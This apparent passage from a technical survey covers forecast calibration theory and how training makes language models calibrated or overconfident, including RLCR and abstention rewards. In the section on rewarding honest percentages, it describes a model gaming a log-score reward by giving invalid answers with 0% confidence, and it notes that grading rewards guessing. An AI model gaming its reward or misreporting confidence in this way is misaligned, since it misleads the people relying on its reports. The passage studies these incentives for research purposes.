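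Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used a version that involves chance. If the forecast x is at most 50%, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and if the forecast is higher, it rains with probability 1 − x. It therefore rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%. Dawid had proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster's own prior assigns probability 1 to the forecaster being calibrated in the long run. Oakes showed that for every prior there is some weather for which the forecaster is not calibrated.

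Outcomes can also depend on forecasts without any adversary. Suppose the agent forecasts the probability that an invoice will end up in the right account, and the bookkeeper corrects every invoice with a forecast below 50%. Then among the invoices where the agent's own pick is wrong, the booking ends up right exactly when the forecast was below 50%, which is Dawid's sequence. The agent can avoid this particular problem by instead forecasting whether its own pick is right, regardless of any later correction.

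### Randomising the forecast

The rainmaker loses its advantage if the forecaster draws each forecast at random and the rainmaker must choose the weather before seeing the draw. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises in the right way is calibrated in the long run on every sequence.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an especially simple method. The forecaster uses only a grid of values, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a running *gap* for each one: the number of rainy days that followed this forecast, minus the number there should have been. Two neighbouring values might look like this:

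| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days | Rainy days if calibrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

If some value has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative gap, and picks one at random with probabilities that make the gaps cancel on average. In the table, it announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

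The squares of these two gaps add up to 5. After the next day, the expected sum is 5.42 if it rains and 5.35 if it doesn't, so the rainmaker has little to gain from either choice. If the forecaster had announced 40% instead of choosing at random, rain would have raised the sum to 7.76. Repeating this balancing every day keeps the gaps small compared with the number of days. A slight variant of the method, using a grid of 1% steps, reduces the average calibration error to half a percentage point in the long run.

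This procedure doesn't try to predict tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting", because the forecaster only arranges for its track record to improve whatever happens. It can also use very little randomness. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) had already given a method that randomises only between two neighbouring values, which hides just the last digit of the forecast. That digit has to stay hidden, because if the weather can react to the number actually drawn, Dawid's sequence defeats the forecaster again and the error goes back to at least 50 points. Randomising therefore wouldn't help with the bookkeeper who acts on the number she is shown.

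*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) writes out a different proof, which Hart first gave in 1995, that shows how many days calibration takes. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. It could then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of N equally spaced values. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N). Luck adds a second error, because it may not rain on exactly 70% of the days that have a 70% probability. After T days this second error averages at most ½√(N/T), which equals 1/(2N) when T = N³. So the total expected error is at most 1/N after N³ days.

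The forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't need to. In a finite game where both players may randomise, if a player has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, it also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. The step from "a reply to each" to "one strategy for all" is invalid in ordinary logic (every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children), and people found the conclusion hard to believe. Hart reports that Foster and Vohra's paper took seven years to publish, after many rejections on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The minimax argument proves only that a strategy exists, whereas the balancing method can be programmed in a few lines.

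### How fast the error can fall

Theorists usually measure the *cumulative* calibration error over T rounds,

Σ |m(p) − p · n(p)|, summed over every forecast p used,

where n(p) is the number of rounds with forecast p and m(p) the number of those in which the outcome was 1. Dividing by T gives the ECE with a separate bin for each distinct forecast. Hart's bound of 1/N after N³ rounds corresponds to a cumulative error of order T^(2/3).

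*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) lowered that exponent by a small, unspecified constant, the first improvement in more than two decades. The proof uses a game played on a row of cells, which stand for ranges of probability from 0 to 1. One player points to an empty cell. The other puts a plus or a minus in it, and may first erase any minuses to the cell's left and any pluses to its right. If the forecasts are of rain, a plus marks a forecast value after which it has rained too often. When the probability of rain is lower than that value, the forecaster can announce the value again and expect to reduce the surplus, which is why the second player may erase pluses to the right. Dagan and colleagues proved that a forecaster can beat T^(2/3) if the second player can keep the number of remaining signs well below the number of cells,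 and they found a strategy that does this.

Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, simplified the strategy and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. This was still the lowest known in early December 2026. In the other direction, fair coin tosses alone force an error of order √T, and Dagan and colleagues proved that some sequences force at least order T^0.54389. Ignoring constants, these bounds come to the following after a million rounds:

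| Bound | Year | Cumulative error | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster can guarantee T^(2/3) | 1998 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| A forecaster can guarantee T^0.66294 | 2026 | 9,500 | 0.95% |
| No forecaster can guarantee less than T^0.54389 | 2024 | 1,830 | 0.18% |
| No forecaster can guarantee less than T^0.5 | older | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The improvement since 1998 matters more for theory than for practice, because unknown constants could easily outweigh it and the new methods are slow. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave the first version that runs in polynomial time, but that time grows as T^(7/2), or about 10²¹ steps for a million rounds. The lower bound is more informative, because it holds even when outcomes don't react to the agent's forecasts.

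### Smooth calibration error

The classical measure treats 49.9% and 50% as unrelated forecasts. That is why tiny changes to a set of forecasts could raise ECE from zero to almost 0.5 in Gopalan and Hu's example. *Smooth calibration error* removes the problem by giving similar forecasts similar weights:

smCE = the largest possible value of Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t),

where p_t is the forecast in round t and y_t the outcome. The function f gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves.

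Suppose a forecaster alternates between 49% and 51% for 1,000 days, and it rains on every 49% day and no 51% day, as in Dawid's sequence. The classical cumulative error is 510, or 51% per day. In the smooth error, the weights f gives the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.02, so the total is 255 × 0.02 = 5.1, or about 0.5% per day. The smaller error seems fairer, since the forecast was always about 50% and it rained half the time.

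A deterministic forecaster can therefore achieve a small smooth calibration error, although it can't achieve a small classical one. Foster and Hart point out that this makes the guarantee hold even when the forecast is revealed before the outcome is settled, so it covers the bookkeeper who reacts to the agent's forecast.

But the guarantee is weaker for anyone who acts on a sharp cut-off. In the example, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. Classical calibration would rule this out. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that people who treat classically calibrated forecasts as true probabilities have no long-run regret, whatever the decision. With smooth calibration, people have to respond to the forecast more gradually. If their chance of taking the umbrella rises steadily from 0 at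 a forecast of 45% to 1 at 55%, they make the right choice on 40% of the days instead of none, and a wider range would bring this closer to half. An agent that asks for help when its confidence is below a fixed cut-off has the same weakness, but only if the outcomes depend on which side of the cut-off its confidence falls.

A related measure, *calibration distance*, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. In the umbrella example it is 10, because the smallest such change moves each of the 1,000 forecasts by one percentage point, to 50%. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposed this distance as the standard for judging other measures and proved that smooth calibration error is within a constant factor of a slightly relaxed version of it.

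Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, proved that a forecaster can keep this distance to order √T, but their method was impractical. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*, then found a method simple enough to explain in full. It tracks an imaginary forecaster who is allowed to peek at the outcome:

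1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal steps. For each grid value, keep the imaginary forecaster's *bias*: its forecasts minus the outcomes, added up over the rounds in which it used that value.
2. Find two neighbouring values where the lower one has a bias of zero or less and the higher one a bias of zero or more. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.
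3. Announce either of the two.
4. When the outcome arrives, record that the imaginary forecaster chose whichever of the two was closer to it.

If the outcome is 1, the imaginary forecaster gets the higher value, whose bias was zero or more, and this round pushes that bias down. If the outcome is 0, it gets the lower value, and the round pushes that value's bias up. Every bias therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the imaginary forecaster's cumulative error over all m + 1 values is at most m + 1. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/m per round, or T/m in total. The distance is therefore at most T/m + m + 1. Setting m = √T makes this bound 2√T + 1 for every sequence, with no hidden constants. After a million rounds, the bound is 2,001, or about 0.2% per round.

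No method can do better than order √T. One might expect coin tosses to prove this, but Qiao and Zheng found that they don't. Against fair coins, a forecaster can shade its forecasts slightly above or below 50% to cancel the accumulated surplus of heads or tails, and its calibration distance then grows more slowly than any power of T. (These shaded forecasts are less truthful than a constant 50%, so a good calibration score can again reward misreporting.)

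*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) closes the gap with a rainmaker that makes such corrections add to the smooth error. When it has rained more than forecast, this rainmaker raises the probability of rain above 50%. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster has to forecast an even higher probability. It then overshoots only on days with high forecasts, and the smooth error includes overshoots concentrated in this way. If the surplus still reaches √T/3, the rainmaker makes it rain every day from then on, so the surplus can never shrink. The rainmaker handles a deficit the same way in reverse. The expected smooth error is therefore at least (9/155)√T, or about 58 after a million rounds.

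### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass?

A forecaster that only balances its past errors doesn't need to know any meteorology. Foster and Vohra (2011) concede in *Calibration* that a calibration test can't distinguish this forecaster from an expert who knows the true probabilities.

A theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni extends this well beyond calibration. It covers any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and, whatever the true probabilities are, passes a forecaster who knows them at least 95% of the time. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass at least 95% of the time, on every sequence. This again follows from the minimax theorem, because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass by announcing them, so some randomised strategy passes without knowing them.

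One reply is to check calibration on selected days as well as overall. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and two rainy days forever, and the forecast is always 50%. The forecast is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry days, because those are always rainy. Each way of selecting days is a *checking rule*, and one can add as many as one likes. Foster and Vohra report that some forecasting method passes every rule a computer could apply. It would be odd to call that method ignorant, though, since it must eventually predict every such pattern in the weather. A real forecaster can't run all the rules, and limits on computation can make a test harder to pass without knowledge. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that a forecaster can pass without knowledge only if it can also factor large numbers, which most experts believe takes ordinary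 computers far too long.

Proper scoring rules detect an uninformative forecaster more directly, as the Brier score did with the agent that always gives 70%. But a score can only rank forecasters against each other and can't certify a single one. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is poor if the weather is predictable but the best possible if rain really has a 50% chance each day, independent of everything the forecaster could know.

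Comparing a forecaster with an informed one therefore works better than testing it alone. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the other gave a particular forecast. If one of them knows the true probabilities, an ignorant rival can't be sure of passing. But if none of the forecasters being compared knows the true probabilities, they can all pass.

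The "calibeating" method of Foster and Hart (2023) recalibrates the invoice agent's stated confidence. When the agent states a confidence of 0.9, for example, the method replaces it with the share of right picks among all earlier cases marked 0.9. This is histogram binning that updates after every outcome. On any sequence, its long-run Brier score is at least as good as the best score achievable by relabelling the agent's confidence levels in hindsight. The simple version is deterministic, so Dawid's sequence can still make it miscalibrated, but a randomised version is calibrated as well. Both versions keep whatever ability the agent had to separate right answers from wrong ones.

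### Calibration on unproved mathematical claims

The same ideas apply to facts that are already determined but too hard to work out, such as a distant digit of π or whether a certain program ever stops. Ordinary probability theory helps little here because it requires every provable statement to have probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

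The algorithm treats its probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time and buy or sell at each day's prices. The defining requirement is that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Most of the algorithm's good properties follow from this requirement. For example, if the prices of a certain kind of statement were predictably too low, a trader could violate the requirement by repeatedly buying those shares.

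The calibration theorem applies to a sequence of statements, each of which can eventually be proved or disproved. If infinitely many of them have prices between 79% and 81%, the running share of true statements among those keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it. The share may move away between returns, because a trader who bets on such an error may have to wait a very long time to be paid. The paper proves that this does not happen for statements with feedback, where the answer to each one becomes available before the next one that counts.

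The algorithm also learns to price statements about its own prices accurately. If today's price for a statement lies clearly between 60% and 70%, then its price for "today's price for this statement is between 60% and 70%" approaches 100% as the days go on. This accuracy can't be infinitely precise, because Dawid's sequence has a counterpart in logic, a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50%. A price below 50% makes the statement true and any other price makes it false, so no price is right. The algorithm's price for such statements converges to 50%. Its traders have to adjust their orders continuously as prices change, so they can't exploit the last digits of a price, much as the rainmaker couldn't exploit the last digit of a randomised forecast.

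These guarantees are all asymptotic, with no bound on how many days the prices take to become good, so they allow any finite number of bad forecasts first. The algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems. Its existence proves that a computable reasoner can have calibrated self-knowledge of this kind, which was not obvious, but it gives no error rate for an actual agent comparable to the 0.2% above.

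### When outcomes arrive late or never

Every rate in this section assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome of each round before making the next forecast. This assumption often fails for agents. In the mild case, the outcome arrives late. If the agent learns whether each pick was right within 100 invoices, it can rotate through 100 copies of the method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, so that each copy receives its last outcome before its next turn. Each copy handles 10,000 of a million invoices, with a distance of at most 201. The distances add up to at most 20,100, so the guarantee weakens from 0.2% to 2% per invoice.

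Outcomes that never arrive are much worse. Suppose nobody checks the invoices that the agent books alone. They might all be right or all be wrong, and the agent would see the same thing either way. If its average confidence on them is 80%, its calibration error is 20 points in the first case and 80 in the second. The two errors always add up to 100 points, so for any method, randomised or not, at least one of them is 50 or more. An agent that learns outcomes only when it asks for help therefore has no guarantee of this kind for the cases it handles alone.

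## How training makes language models calibrated or overconfident

An agent may never learn whether the invoices it booked without asking for help were right, but the developers who train its language model have the right answers to many of their training questions. They can use those answers to train the model to state confidence that matches how often it is right. But most training uses them only to reward right answers, which tends to make models overconfident.

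### Four sources of confidence

A language model's confidence can come from four sources, and they can disagree about the same answer.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model computes, at each step of writing, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. But different wordings of the same answer, such as "Acme Ltd" and "the Acme account", split the probability between them. Models that reason in writing also usually settle on an answer during the reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer get nearly 100% even when the reasoning was shaky. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.36 for average token probability on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A common variant is to show the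 model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

*Stated percentages* are easier to get, since one only has to ask. But the model generates the number like any other text, so it is tied to the truth only if training made it so. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten small models how likely they were to answer each of several multiple-choice questions correctly. The correlation between these estimates and the models' actual accuracy was 0.04.

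*Agreement among repeated answers* requires running the model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer, even if the wording differs. This takes several times as much computation, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

*Probes* are small formulas, usually linear, that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) to predict whether the model's answer is right. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Damani and colleagues fitted a probe that had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on six other sets of questions.

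For a single invoice, the agent's chosen account might have a token probability of 99% and a stated confidence of 90%. Seven of ten repeated runs might pick that account, and a probe might give it 62%. A developer can correct any of these numbers using held-out examples, but each correction only helps for the type of estimate it was fitted to.

### Why next-word training tends to calibrate

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The loss for each token is the logarithmic score of the model's prediction, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

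No real model reaches that optimum, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that even an imperfect model should end up roughly calibrated. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. Suppose the model gives them 60% of its total probability, but they make up only 50% of real text. Now multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The average loss changes by

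ln(0.6s + 0.4) − 0.5 ln s.

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the gap between the model's probability and the real frequency. A slightly smaller s would reduce the loss, and the best value, 2/3, closes the gap. As long as the gap remains, a simple adjustment can improve the model, and training should find it if the network is flexible enough to make it.

This argument covers only one cut-off, so its guarantee is much weaker than a low ECE. It also concerns agreement with text rather than with the truth. If 30% of the texts on some subject repeat a misconception, a well-calibrated model will repeat it 30% of the time.

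Still, the prediction fits OpenAI's well-known 2023 plots for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show good calibration after pretraining and clearly worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This stage doesn't minimise the logarithmic score, so the argument above doesn't apply to it.

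### Why a calibrated model produces some falsehoods

A model that matches the frequencies of text will sometimes hallucinate, meaning that it will produce plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof starts from an estimate that the mathematician Alan Turing devised. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear in it exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in future text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements of this kind that are not in the sample. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

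Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds for at least 99% of training samples, is

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The third term is tiny for lunches, because there are so many possible false stories. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is about 0.82 and the bound says nothing.

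Kalai and colleagues later proved a sharper version that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of 100 million training examples are about birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. They also proved that some calibrated model errs only slightly more than 20% of the time, so the share of facts seen once almost determines the error rate.

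The theorem gives no reason to expect falsehoods about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It also doesn't show that falsehoods are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, which compares how often a model produces a statement with how often similar statements occur in text.

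That sense differs from calibration of stated confidence, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that states well-calibrated confidence and makes few errors. An agent handling an invoice from a supplier it has never seen can give its best guess with 5% confidence or leave the invoice to the bookkeeper. Whether it does either depends mostly on training after pretraining.

### Grading that rewards guessing

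Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

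Developers want their models to do well on these tests. If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

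p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |

The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at 67%. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

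Earlier tests also penalised errors, but the model usually wasn't told how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated in the question, because the best policy depends on it. A model that knows the threshold can be cautious when errors are penalised heavily and bolder when they are penalised lightly. An examiner can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

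### Rewarding an honest percentage

Damani and colleagues put confidence directly into the reward. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the usual reward for a right answer minus the Brier score.

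One might worry that this combination invites cheating. The Brier score alone certainly does, because a model can get a perfect one by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. But the combined reward rules this out. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is never negative, so the best report is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if the agent reports its confidence honestly, it earns an expected reward of 0.64 for choosing an account that is right with probability 0.8, and 0.25 for one that is right with probability 0.5. It earns 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, and an expected reward of 0 if it chooses the second account and claims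 to be certain.

RLCR is related to the rule with thresholds. Multiplying the points in that rule by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If an examiner draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, its average score is q − q²/2 if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. This is exactly half the RLCR reward, so training with RLCR prepares the model for all thresholds at once.

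Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. Even with accurate confidence, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less on average than a deliberately wrong one. Increasing the reward for right answers reduces this problem but never removes it. With five points for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer still earns more than an attempt with less than about a 2% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with a large enough reward for right answers if, at every confidence level, the score's penalty for a right answer exceeds its penalty for a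 wrong one by no more than a fixed amount. The logarithmic score doesn't meet this condition, because the difference grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero.

They tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to do that nearly every time, so its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE was perfect. With the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The failure did not occur on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version performed only slightly worse than the Brier version.

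### How well RLCR worked

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one, and a third had neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

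| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

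When rewarded only for right answers, the model stated a confidence near 100% almost every time. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 63%, so its ECE there was 0.37. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

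The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis of what might be wrong. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and it wrote less than half as much text. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers barely helped, and its ECE was still 0.34.

On the other six sets, RLCR cut the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. An agent with a cut-off of 70% would act alone on many cases where its real chance of being right was closer to 50%. On these sets, the RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question, with the total exceeding 100%.

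### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem gives the best report for an answer whose chance of being right is p. Since a written answer is already either right or wrong, p must be the chance given what the model knows and can work out. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds this report, or that the model will keep reporting honestly on new kinds of question.

If a model were right on 60% of the training questions where it stated 80% confidence, changing the stated confidence to 60% would raise its average reward without changing any answer. So a model that earns the highest reward it can must be calibrated on the training questions, provided it can adjust its stated confidence in this way. But reinforcement learning improves a model in small steps based on sampled answers, and no proof guarantees that it reaches that reward.

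In practice, the result depends on the model. On HotpotQA, the same method cut the ECE of OLMo-2-7B from 0.38 to 0.09, but cut that of the newer Qwen3-8B only from 0.36 to 0.23. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models with RLCR on mathematics problems and found an ECE of 0.16 to 0.29 on mathematics tests and 0.20 to 0.28 on other subjects. The mathematics tests included competition problems, which may be harder than most of the training questions. One model, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, was also less accurate after RLCR, getting 52% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 59% after training for right answers only.

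Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the squared difference between the two confidences grows, and if the answer is wrong, it falls as the square of the confidence in the reasoning grows. RL-ARC reduced the ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19, and the Llama model recovered more than half of its lost accuracy.

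However, the extra terms change which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward. If both terms have a weight of 1, that confidence is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the answer is right. This is 40% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 69% for one with an 80% chance. RL-ARC thus rewards some underconfidence, which may be part of why it does well on new subjects, where models tend to be overconfident.

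Another remedy is to give the model a better target than a single right or wrong result. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each training question and measured how much they varied in meaning. They converted this variation into a probability of error with Platt scaling, and then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. The answers themselves stayed fixed, so the model could not gain by giving wrong ones. These are the results for a model trained on trivia and search-engine questions and then tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

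| Reward | ECE, questions like those in training | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.0% | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Brier score only | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Closeness to the calibrated target | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The two trained models were equally good at separating right from wrong mathematics answers, but only one stated confidence levels that matched its accuracy. The experiment used only one underlying model and one new subject, so the 3.2% may be partly due to luck. However, there is independent evidence that agreement among a model's answers carries over to new subjects better than what the model learns about its own accuracy.

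### What models learn when they learn confidence

Yax and colleagues trained their ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. For each question, the researchers computed two quantities from the probabilities the model gave to the options. *Accuracy* was the probability of the correct option. *Consistency* measured how concentrated the probabilities were, from 0 if all options were equally probable to 1 if one option had all the probability. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

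After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics that the researchers had kept out of training. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because the first figure comes from stated numbers and the second from a probe trained together with the model.) But the confidence followed different quantities on different questions. These are the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B:

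| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, different specialties from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the model was often highly confident when it consistently chose the same wrong option. It had learned to predict whether it would give a definite answer, which usually goes along with being right.

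The same pattern appeared across models and subjects. After models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed their accuracy on other arithmetic questions but their consistency on science and medicine questions. Confidence followed consistency more closely on questions that were less similar to the training questions, as measured by a separate text-similarity model. During training, confidence followed consistency first and accuracy later.

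Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, but it needs to see its results on tropical diseases, as an outside observer would, to learn that it is usually wrong about them. They suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that there may be no internal difference between the two.

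If this holds for larger models, training for calibration will not prevent the most dangerous failures to ask for help. Suppose a new supplier has almost the same name as an old one, and the agent picks the old account every time. Its confidence will be high, and more training on other suppliers won't lower it. The experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, so models that can check their work in writing may do better.

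### Confidence that matches the model's own doubts

Some researchers train a model's confidence to match how often the model would give the same answer again, whether or not that answer is right. They call such confidence *faithful*. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained two families of small models to attach a faithful confidence to every sentence.

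Their reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting. The model must also predict what share of its sentences will have a faithful confidence. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, those with accurate predictions count up to twice as much in training. The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets, using a faithfulness score on which 1 is perfect:

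| Model | Before | Same rewards, no extra weight | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them. In a second step, another model turns the numbers into phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", with little loss of faithfulness.

Faithful confidence lets the user see how unsure the model is, which isn't possible if the model always states 100%. But an agent that picks the same wrong account in ten runs out of ten and states 100% is still perfectly faithful. Training that made confidence more faithful also didn't always bring it closer to the truth. For Llama, the Brier score of the underlying agreement among answers, where lower is better, was 0.26 with the full method and 0.20 without the extra weight. A developer who wants confidence to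 be both faithful and accurate can train for faithfulness and then correct the numbers with held-out examples.

### Training a model to abstain

An agent doesn't strictly need to state its confidence as a percentage if it can learn when to say "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B could learn this under the rescaled threshold rule, in which a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and abstaining scores 0.

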